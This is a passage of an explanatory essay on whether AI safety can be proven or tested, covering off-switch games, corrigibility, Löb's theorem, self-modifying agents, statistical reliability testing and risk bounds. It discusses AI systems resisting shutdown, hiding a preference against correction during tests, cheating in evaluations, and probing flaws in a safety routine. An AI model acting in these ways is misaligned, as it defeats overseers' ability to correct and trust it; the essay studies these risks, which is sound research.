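The essay says that every repair improves the odds a little, but that this route is still almost guaranteed to fail. Its author reached that estimate by repeatedly imagining designs that would pass every test and still go wrong later, and concedes that this can overestimate the risk because it encourages people to invent implausible flaws. The ship example gives developers good reason to want more than test results, but it doesn't show how likely failure is.

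### Machines that are unsure what people want

Another proposal is to make a machine accept correction by leaving it uncertain about human aims. In an assistance game, the machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple case in which a robot has a plan and three options: carry it out at once and bypass the off-switch, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If the robot waits, a person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

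Suppose the robot gives its plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person chooses rationally, and strictly better when the robot also thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

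But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability p, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 14p, and the robot prefers to bypass the switch once p exceeds 43%. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident in its plan.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot bypasses the switch |
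|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot is sometimes right to prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler turn it off. Resisting shutdown is dangerous when the machine is certain of its judgment but mistaken.

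MIRI calls a version of this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The system is uncertain only about the colour, so it has a reason to pay attention to people until it learns the colour, but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips. It may even resist being switched off before then, because it expects to do more good by its own standard once it knows more.

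One reply is that a machine will end up doing what people want if its initial assumptions allow for their real aims and it learns properly from the evidence, so people would lose little by being unable to stop it. This seems right, but people want an off-switch mainly for cases where the assumptions are wrong.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through such a case. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) A machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person values. There is a 10% chance that the machine has a sign error that makes the −50 look like +54.

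A faulty machine takes the gamble whatever the person tells it, because it rates the gamble as better in both cases. In 5% of games the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5 per game. No game can gain the person more than 2, so the average result is a loss. Giving the machine the option to shut down partway through the gamble doesn't help, because a faulty machine's calculations give it no reason to do so. They allow for uncertainty about what the person values, but not for the possibility that the formula has the wrong sign.

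If programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown command, the person can ask for the safe option and order a shutdown if the machine gambles anyway. That earns 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.9. But this fails if the machine can reach the gamble by a route where nobody can issue the command. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working machine shut down and achieve nothing. Making the machine indifferent to shutdown works if it does slightly worse by avoiding the switch than by leaving it alone, but fails if it does any better.

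Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified module being correct, not on the machine's entire reward function and prior. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee that an assistance-game machine shuts down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. One is especially demanding, since it requires the machine to know everything the person has observed. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where the person has noticed a danger that the machine has missed.

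Christiano is also wary of assistance games, because a slight error in how the machine infers values could turn it into an adversary. He prefers a system that switches off simply because its overseer currently wants it to.

### Rewriting only on proof

A system could instead change itself only when it has a proof that the change is good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a program. One part acts on the world and another searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximise. The searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now would yield more utility than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, the program switches to the new code, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

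If the program keeps its current code, it can still find a better rewrite later. So a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting is not worthwhile, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. But the axioms serve as both the specification and the world model. If the utility function is wrong, the program gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

The program must also ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber does not think this should worry anyone, since people cannot do much either when no proof exists. But in one important case, a proof may be missing even when the new program reasons exactly as well as the old one.

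The reason is Löb's theorem, from 1955. Let T be a set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, and let φ be any statement. The theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

So T can prove the statement "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. If T could prove this for every φ, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

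The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves "if T proves S, then φ". T can also prove that it proves S, so it proves φ. This reasoning can take place inside T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ". By the theorem's assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together, these give "if T proves S, then φ", which is equivalent to S. T therefore proves S and, by the earlier reasoning, φ.

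*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies the theorem to agents that build other agents very like themselves, with similar goals. Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove from T that the action is safe. A is considering building a more capable agent, B, that follows the same rule.

1. Before it builds B, A must prove that whatever B does will be safe.
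2. A can read B's code, so it can prove that B takes an action only if T proves the action safe.
3. To conclude that the action really is safe, A needs the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only if T already proves that the action is safe.
5. A would therefore have to prove in advance that each action B might take is safe.

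This defeats the purpose of building B, which was to handle situations and find proofs that A could not. B isn't necessarily dangerous. If A's proofs are reliable, B's are too, but A cannot prove this from T.

A could start with stronger axioms: T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that used only T. That successor would face the same problem with its own successor, and could approve only an agent with weaker axioms. With 100 layers of such assumptions, the line of successors could continue for 100 generations, each with weaker axioms than the one before.

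Some rewrites avoid the problem. If A can prove that new code makes exactly the same decisions as the old code, only faster, A does not have to assume that T is trustworthy. The obstacle applies when the successor can make decisions that its predecessor has not already made.

### Confidence instead of certainty

People trust their future judgement without proving that it will be right. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes mathematically how a computer could do something similar. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer.

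"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the algorithm charges 5 cents for shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7", for digits too far along to compute yet. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who buys one share for each of 1,000 digits pays $50, eventually collects about $100, and can repeat this indefinitely. To count as a logical inductor, an algorithm must set its prices so that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Its price for these shares must therefore settle near 10 cents.

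A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. Roughly, if it assumes that it will give a claim at least 90% probability after more computation, it gives the claim about 90% or more now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a related property: the inductor does not expect its later beliefs to be wrong, on balance, in any particular direction. Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust, because the inductor never proves that its later beliefs are true.

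Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and does not make decisions, and its good properties hold only in the long run. They also prove that an algorithm remains a logical inductor even if somebody changes its beliefs on any finite number of days. A system could therefore meet the guarantee and still make a terrible judgement on the day it approves its successor.

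The theorem also concerns the inductor's trust in the same algorithm after more computation. A redesigned successor might reason differently or have other aims, so the inductor would have to judge it on the evidence, as people do.

### Tests instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the demand for proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Even an extra tool may help or confuse a coding agent, depending on the underlying model's training.

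Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, each made of a fixed language model and code that controls its tools and working methods. In each round, the system picks an agent, which studies records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and rewrites its code. The new agent then takes coding tests, and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original agent made all the modifications instead, progress soon slowed, so the agents seem to have become better at improving code as well as writing it.

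Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, this one does not require each change to be an improvement. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower on SWE-bench than their own parents. Keeping weaker agents is a good way to search for better ones, provided the weaker agents can do no harm. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a strict time limit, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

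They also warn that if the tests leave out properties such as safety, the process could amplify misalignment over successive generations. Each generation would further optimise a coding score that doesn't measure those properties. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that there is a mismatch even between agents' scores on coding benchmarks and their potential for further self-improvement. An agent's good behaviour in tests could likewise be a poor guide to how the successors it designs will behave.

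In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people set the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not change them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents also make the procedure for modifying agents editable. This allows wider improvement but leaves fewer fixed parts for people to check.

### Can safety survive constant change?

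Gumbau Mezquita argues that no general method can certify that a self-modifying system will stay safe. The second half of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. The main theorem is that, under some technical conditions, if a rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next version keeps the same safety status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

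The paper then concludes that even for programs already known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe. The paper's own example refutes this. There, a program has the desired property if it gives an answer for every whole number, and the modification deletes all its answers except the one for zero. Every program with the property loses it, so an algorithm that always predicted failure would always be right. The conclusion is true for some other modifications. Suppose a modification removes a program's answer to the first input for which the answer is 0, and its answers to all later inputs. To predict whether the modified program will still answer every input, an algorithm would have to determine whether the original ever answers 0, which is undecidable.

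A system that keeps changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate if its designers choose a rule for self-modification that never makes a safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have one, but the theorem does not cover such rules. For example, the tank controller could rewrite its filling schedule every night, for as long as it runs, while a small fixed routine closed the valve at 900 litres whatever the schedule required. One proof about that routine would cover every future schedule, as long as no rewrite could alter the routine and the world model stayed accurate.

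A system that accepts only changes it can check in this way avoids undecidability because it can reject any change it fails to prove safe, so it does not have to determine whether every possible change is safe. It avoids Löb's theorem because the proof is about the valve routine and does not assume that whatever a successor proves is true. However, the system must reject many good changes and keep part of itself fixed. The method also needs a rule as definite as "close the valve at 900 litres", and nobody has stated "never cause a catastrophe" that precisely.

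Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the changes or the property avoids the theorem, and that the theorem does not show self-modifying systems to be unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita also warns that if a new version starts running before its check is complete, it acts without a certificate until the check finishes. Developers can prevent this by making the system wait, although this may put them at a disadvantage if competitors do not do the same.

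Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by another AI system does not solve the general problem either. A weak supervisor will miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them all would itself need a supervisor, and so on without end. This argument applies to supervisors that must determine for themselves whether a system is safe. If the system has to supply a proof that it is safe, the chain of supervisors can end with a small, fixed proof checker.

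*Designing for perpetual control* opens with a 2024 remark by Yampolskiy about systems that keep learning and rewriting their code: "It's a perpetual motion problem we're trying to solve." Physicists know that nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine, he says, yet people in AI promise a perpetual safety device that will make each version as safe as the last. The essay adds that if only a tiny fraction of the paths open to a learning machine are safe, the machine will probably leave them given enough time. It accepts that no machine will run forever, but argues that the longer people want control to last, the better the comparison fits.

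The comparison leaves out why perpetual motion is impossible. A perpetual-motion machine would have to do work without an outside source of energy, which would violate the conservation of energy. No known law similarly forces an AI system's aims to drift, and the system can draw on outside energy and correction. Digital error correction can keep stored information almost unchanged for an extremely long time. The essay's stronger point is that a system's effects on a changing world are much harder to correct than its stored data, but the essay asserts without demonstrating that control mechanisms would fail.

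One commenter replied that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic applies to it. If the argument worked, people would be bound to destroy themselves eventually even without AI. The argument would then give no special reason to fear AI unless AI was likely to go wrong sooner or do more damage.

### Leaving alignment research to AI

If Christiano's ravine exists, developers have a reason to hand over much of the alignment work to AI systems, since systems that are close enough to what people want would help design successors that are closer still. Zhang and colleagues see a similar opportunity in self-improving agents, which might develop better safeguards or make themselves more transparent if they were rewarded for it in tests. They expect that it will be hard to preserve such features as a system changes. One option they suggest is a component that the system cannot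 modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of it.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that AI help would not remove the main difficulty. An AI researcher that made small adjustments to present methods would run out of visible problems to fix, just as people would. To do better, it would have to invent a way of building AI that let engineers predict how the AI would behave in new conditions, which amounts to doing the engineers' job from scratch. The essay also argues that developers would be unlikely to catch problems by introducing each new ability slowly. A system capable of doing the research could probably recognise a test, so if it discovered that it would prefer not to be corrected, it might leave no evidence of this.

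How much developers must trust the AI system depends on what it produces. They can run a proof through a checker and reproduce a bug that the system has found in their safeguards, so they can use both without trusting the system. But if the system recommends a training method for keeping a much more capable successor honest, nobody can test the method on that successor until it exists, so developers would have to rely on the system's reasoning. They would struggle to find a subtle error in that reasoning, or a deliberate one.

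## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

Developers who have no proof that an AI system is safe can run it many times and count its failures. A long record without failures is good evidence that failures are uncommon, but demonstrating a lower failure rate takes more trials.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is, as before, (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would give such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

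(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: n trials without a failure support the claim that the failure probability per trial is below about 3/n.

| Failure probability per trial | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed at one trial an hour |
|---|---|---|
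| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 12 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, but the time testing takes still depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a chatbot answer that takes a minute, 10,000 copies could complete three billion trials in about seven months. If it is an agent's day-long project, the same number of copies would need about 820 years. A person or program would also have to judge all three billion results without missing a failure.

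### A hundred thousand years of testing

Aircraft engineers met this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this still leaves about a 10% chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement is not unreasonable, but testing one system for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years.

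In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail once in ten billion hours on average. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such low failure rates for this kind of software.

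The difficulty comes from the number of inputs. Flight software may handle ten inputs a second, which is 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and each took a tenth of a second to test, testing to the same target would take only 1.3 years. An AI system that made a few major decisions a year would be easier to test in this respect, if testers could invent enough realistic decisions to test it on.

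Littlewood and Strigini ask what a person should believe after a clean test. If the person starts with no information about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50% and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the system must already have run for a billion. Anyone who wants to reach that conclusion sooner must start with strong reasons for confidence, and the conclusion then depends mostly on those reasons.

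Fixing faults found in testing makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, raising the estimated average time to the next failure from 289 units to 1,054 took an increase in total test time from 6,380 units to 74,364. Faults that frequently cause errors get fixed early, and the rest are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

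A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the only way to be confident in the repaired program is to run it for a long time again. This is a particular problem for language models because retraining a model to remove one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere. When researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, for example, its advice on unrelated subjects changed.

### "Possibly perfect" systems

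Engineers can get past some of these limits by pairing a complex system with one simple enough to have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, take the idea from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was free of faults, so the requirement was that the system should fail in at most one of every 1,000 cases where the reactor has to shut down. A second, much simpler system, hard-wired instead of programmed, can also shut down the reactor.

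Littlewood and Rushby call a system like the second one "possibly perfect". Perfect here means it will never suffer a critical failure. Assessors can't be certain of this, so they estimate the probability that the system is perfect. A proof that the system meets its specification raises that probability, but not to 100%, because the specification may be wrong.

Let a be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and let b be the probability that the simple system is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. The pair then fails only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect, so the chance of failure is at most

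a × b.

Multiplying is valid only if knowing that the simple system is imperfect wouldn't help predict whether the complex one will fail on this demand. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this condition holds because imperfection is a property of the whole system, not of how it handles one demand. Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two complex systems this way, because a demand that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

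The two systems might still share a cause of failure, such as a faulty sensor or a misunderstanding about what is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby give this a probability c, which makes the limit

c + (1 − c) × a × b.

Suppose an AI system controls the filling of the 1,000-litre tank, and a small verified routine closes the valve at 900 litres if the AI system has not. Assessors judge that the AI system would let the tank overflow on one dangerous occasion in 1,000, and that there is a 1% chance that the routine is imperfect. They add one in 100,000 for shared causes, such as a broken gauge. With these figures, which come from Littlewood and Rushby's own example, the chance of an overflow per dangerous occasion is at most about two in 100,000. Showing this by testing the pair directly would take about 150,000 failure-free trials, compared with 3,000 to show that the AI system alone fails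 at most once in 1,000.

Shared causes limit how low the total failure rate can go. If a and b both fell to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

Assessors also have to estimate a and b, and their estimates may be linked. If they see the complex system fail, they may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements and so trust the simple system less. Multiplying a and b does not remove this difficulty, which Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. One answer, which Littlewood and Rushby quote from later work, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that a is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that b is, they can be 85% confident that the product is below one in 100 million, even if the two judgements are linked.

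A capable AI system could violate the condition for multiplying by looking for flaws in the routine. Suppose it misbehaves half the time if the routine has a flaw and almost never otherwise. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the AI system misbehaves about 0.5% of the time on average. Multiplying 0.5% by 1% gives a failure probability of 0.005%, but the actual probability is about 0.5%, because the AI system misbehaves almost only when the routine can't stop it.

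*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* points out that a probability of perfection is also useful for a single system. If assessors are 99% sure that a system is perfect, the chance that it will ever fail is at most 1%, however long it runs. If it instead has a constant risk of failure per use, the chance that it will have failed at least once keeps growing with use.

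But 99% confidence is hard to justify. Some confidence could come from the record of earlier systems built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which, if all n previous projects succeeded, a person who started with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 98 in a row to reach 99%. AI developers have no such run of flawless systems.

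### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can sometimes estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for it to happen by chance. In importance sampling, they deliberately choose cases in which the failure is more likely, then adjust the estimate to account for that choice. Suppose a certain word appears in one input in a million, and a model fails on a tenth of the inputs that contain it and on no others. The failure probability is one in ten million, so a tester who picked inputs at random would need about ten million of them to see one failure. If the tester instead puts the word into half of 1,000 inputs, the model will fail on about 50. The word is now 500,000 times as common as usual, so the tester divides the observed failure rate of 5% by 500,000 and gets one in ten million. To do this, the tester has to know, or find out, which word matters.

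In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods of estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular rare one. They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers and fed them random strings of a specified kind. The true probabilities, which they found by running each model about four billion times, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

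Importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the models' internal activity, which was less accurate but does not require finding an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but estimating how often that code will occur is easy because the codes behave as if they were random.

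In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested a method on the same small models that breaks a rare event into more common steps. If an event takes nine steps, and each has a one-in-ten chance given the ones before, its probability is one in a billion. Their estimates were usually less biased than those of the older extrapolation method, which tended to be too high. That tendency made the older method perform better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits, and have not tested the method on models of modern size.

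*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models and more realistic failures, using 313 harmful requests and five open models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

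Angell and colleagues avoided taking 10,000 samples every time by altering each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then correcting for the change. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 harmless answers from the unaltered model would only have supported an upper limit of about one in 170. They also found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

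Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. They estimate the probability that the model will respond in the unwanted way to each query in the small set, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest among many more queries. They model the logarithm of the highest probability as shrinking by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 30,000, for 10,000 queries, and about one in 2,400 for 100,000.

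Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on several behaviours, including giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and choosing options that would increase the model's own power. They extrapolated to as many as 1,000 times the number of queries they started with. In their main tests on dangerous instructions, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. About a third of the forecasts in the main tests were too low.

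This is good enough to warn developers that a failure they have not yet seen is likely to appear in use, but it falls far short of demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion. It also depends on the later queries being of the same kind as the earlier ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ.

### From test rates to real use

Current AI agents misbehave in some ways so often that ordinary tests can measure the rate. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. These figures don't estimate catastrophic risk, because most cheating is not catastrophic. A few hundred runs are enough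 to detect cheating even at the lowest rate, which is about one run in 125.

Measured failure rates can be too low because testers miss failures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, counting any action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower limits because the monitor may have missed some cases.

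The number of scenarios also matters, and running each one more often doesn't make up for having few of them. Suppose a model never cheated in any of 25 scenarios, however many times testers ran each one. If the scenarios were a random sample of the tasks people give to agents, the rule of three would support only the claim that fewer than about 12% of such tasks lead the model to cheat.

In practice, tests are rarely a random sample of real use. Suppose an agent fails on every document in Welsh, and Welsh documents make up one in ten million test tasks but one in 1,000 real ones. The agent would probably pass three million tests without a failure, which supports a failure rate below one in a million, but in use it would fail once in 1,000 tasks. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and wrote in 1993 that nobody could use tests in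 one environment to predict reliability in another. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

### Evidence that fits endlessly many systems

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that testing can never show that a language model is aligned. Arvan wrote the Scientific American essay that calls alignment "a fool's errand", and set out the argument more fully in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025. It runs roughly as follows:

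1. A language model could have learned any of an enormous number of rules for turning inputs into outputs.
2. Researchers can make only finitely many observations of its answers and its internal workings.
3. Those observations fit the hypothesis that the model has learned what its developers intended. They fit equally well endlessly many hypotheses on which it will behave as intended until some untested condition arises, such as a certain date or control of a power grid.
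4. So researchers cannot know that the model is aligned, and may discover that it isn't only when it misbehaves.

The third step is right about tests of a model's outputs, as Agarwal's example of the two thresholds also shows. But the same reasoning applies to bridges and people. Ten million safe lorry crossings fit the hypothesis that a bridge is sound, but they also fit the hypothesis that it will collapse under the next lorry, or the one after that, or any later one. Twenty years of honest work by a cashier fit the hypothesis that the cashier will start stealing tomorrow. If Arvan's argument ruled out trusting AI systems, it would also rule out trusting bridges and cashiers.

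Arvan goes wrong by inferring what people can reasonably believe from the number of bad hypotheses. Infinitely many hypotheses can have a small total probability. If an engineer gives a bridge a 0.5% chance of collapsing under the next lorry, a 0.25% chance under the one after, and half the previous chance under each later one, the total is 1%. The argument therefore rules out certainty based on tests, but not justified confidence.

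However, the comparison with bridges does not show that anyone has such confidence in AI. Engineers have much more reason to trust a bridge than the lorries that have already crossed it. Littlewood and Strigini explain that conventional engineers can draw on a well-understood theory, make small changes to proven designs, and build for more stress than they expect. A bridge that can carry 60 tonnes can also carry 40, so one heavy test covers all lighter loads. Software generally lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. Angell and colleagues' results with reworded requests suggest that language models often lack it too.

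Trust in people also depends on more than their past behaviour. Employers know a lot about how people in general behave, and they can audit the accounts and limit how much money one cashier handles. Arvan similarly recommends that society control AI systems as it controls people, by rewarding good behaviour and deterring or correcting bad behaviour.

Some of Arvan's hypotheses are also more plausible than the idea that a bridge would fail only under one particular lorry. An embezzler may behave honestly until given access to the accounts, and an AI system with the wrong aims could have a similar reason to wait. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their system has a hidden fault. If the fault would appear in one test in 1,000, then 5,000 clean tests reduce that chance to less than 0.1%. If no test would trigger the fault, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the system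 passes.

To demonstrate a lower failure rate than testing can, developers need a different kind of evidence. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic action over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the system might receive in use. Methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity might detect a hidden fault without finding the input that triggers it, but researchers have so far tried them only on simple problems.

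Developers also have a complete copy of the system, which no employer has of a cashier. For a fixed model, the weights and the code that runs them determine the output for every input, and therefore which of Arvan's hypotheses is true. A proof could in principle establish this for all inputs at once, so the finite number of tests would not limit it. Its difficulties would be the computation and the specification it requires.

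## What do those who give up on perfection aim for instead?

Many people who work on AI safety want developers to keep the chance of a stated harm below a stated bound. Regulators license nuclear reactors whose operators can show that a meltdown is unlikely enough, even though nobody has proved that one will never happen. To argue the same way about an AI system, a developer has to specify the harm, the highest acceptable probability, its unit (per action, per use or per year), and the system and use that the claim covers. The developer then needs evidence that the risk is below the bound, and should state the assumptions behind that evidence, because the bound, like a proof, may fail if they are false.

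Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay by a Harvard computer scientist, proposes that AI systems follow their specification precisely where it is clear, and elsewhere do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. For high-stakes uses, its author wants developers to be able to reach any number of "nines" of reliability, perhaps by spending more on safety. Seven nines means success 99.99999% of the time. The author admits that nobody knows how to do this yet. The jury standard removes the need for a complete specification, but it makes failures harder to count, because somebody has to predict a jury's verdict on every doubtful case.

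### How low should the bound be?

American regulators aim for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a nuclear reactor's operation. If 400 reactors only just met this target, there would be one such accident every 25 years on average. People can tolerate that because core damage need not hurt anyone outside the plant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped. For accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early on, the regulators use a stricter figure of about one per 100,000 years of a reactor's operation.

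The aviation requirement of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to a critical system. Crashes also have other causes, and the actual rate of fatal accidents on commercial flights is about one in 16 million, according to Windows on Theory. It took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of roughly 100.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the inventors of assistance games, as saying that companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to levels that people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. The article also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%.

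| Event | Frequency or probability | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | Regulators' target |
| Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | Regulators' target |
| Catastrophic failure of a critical aircraft system | 1 in a billion flight hours | Requirement |
| Fatal accident on a commercial flight | 1 in 16 million flights | Actual record |
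| AI going "really, really badly" | 1 in 4, over no stated period | Amodei's estimate |
| The same, made a million times less likely | 1 in 4 million, over no stated period | Roughly what Russell's remark implies |

Amodei's figure has no time unit, so it can't be compared directly with the others. If the 25% were spread evenly over 50 years, the risk would be about one in 175 per year, more than 50 times the target for core damage, and the harm would be far worse.

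The right bound also depends on the risks people would face without AI. Suppose other dangers, such as pandemics, had a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying civilisation each year, and AI could halve that chance. An AI system that added a risk of up to one in 2,000 per year would then leave people no less safe. Russell's comparison with reactors leaves out this possible benefit, but anyone who relies on the benefit has to show that AI would reduce the other dangers and that narrower systems could not do the same.

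### Who sets it, and from what evidence?

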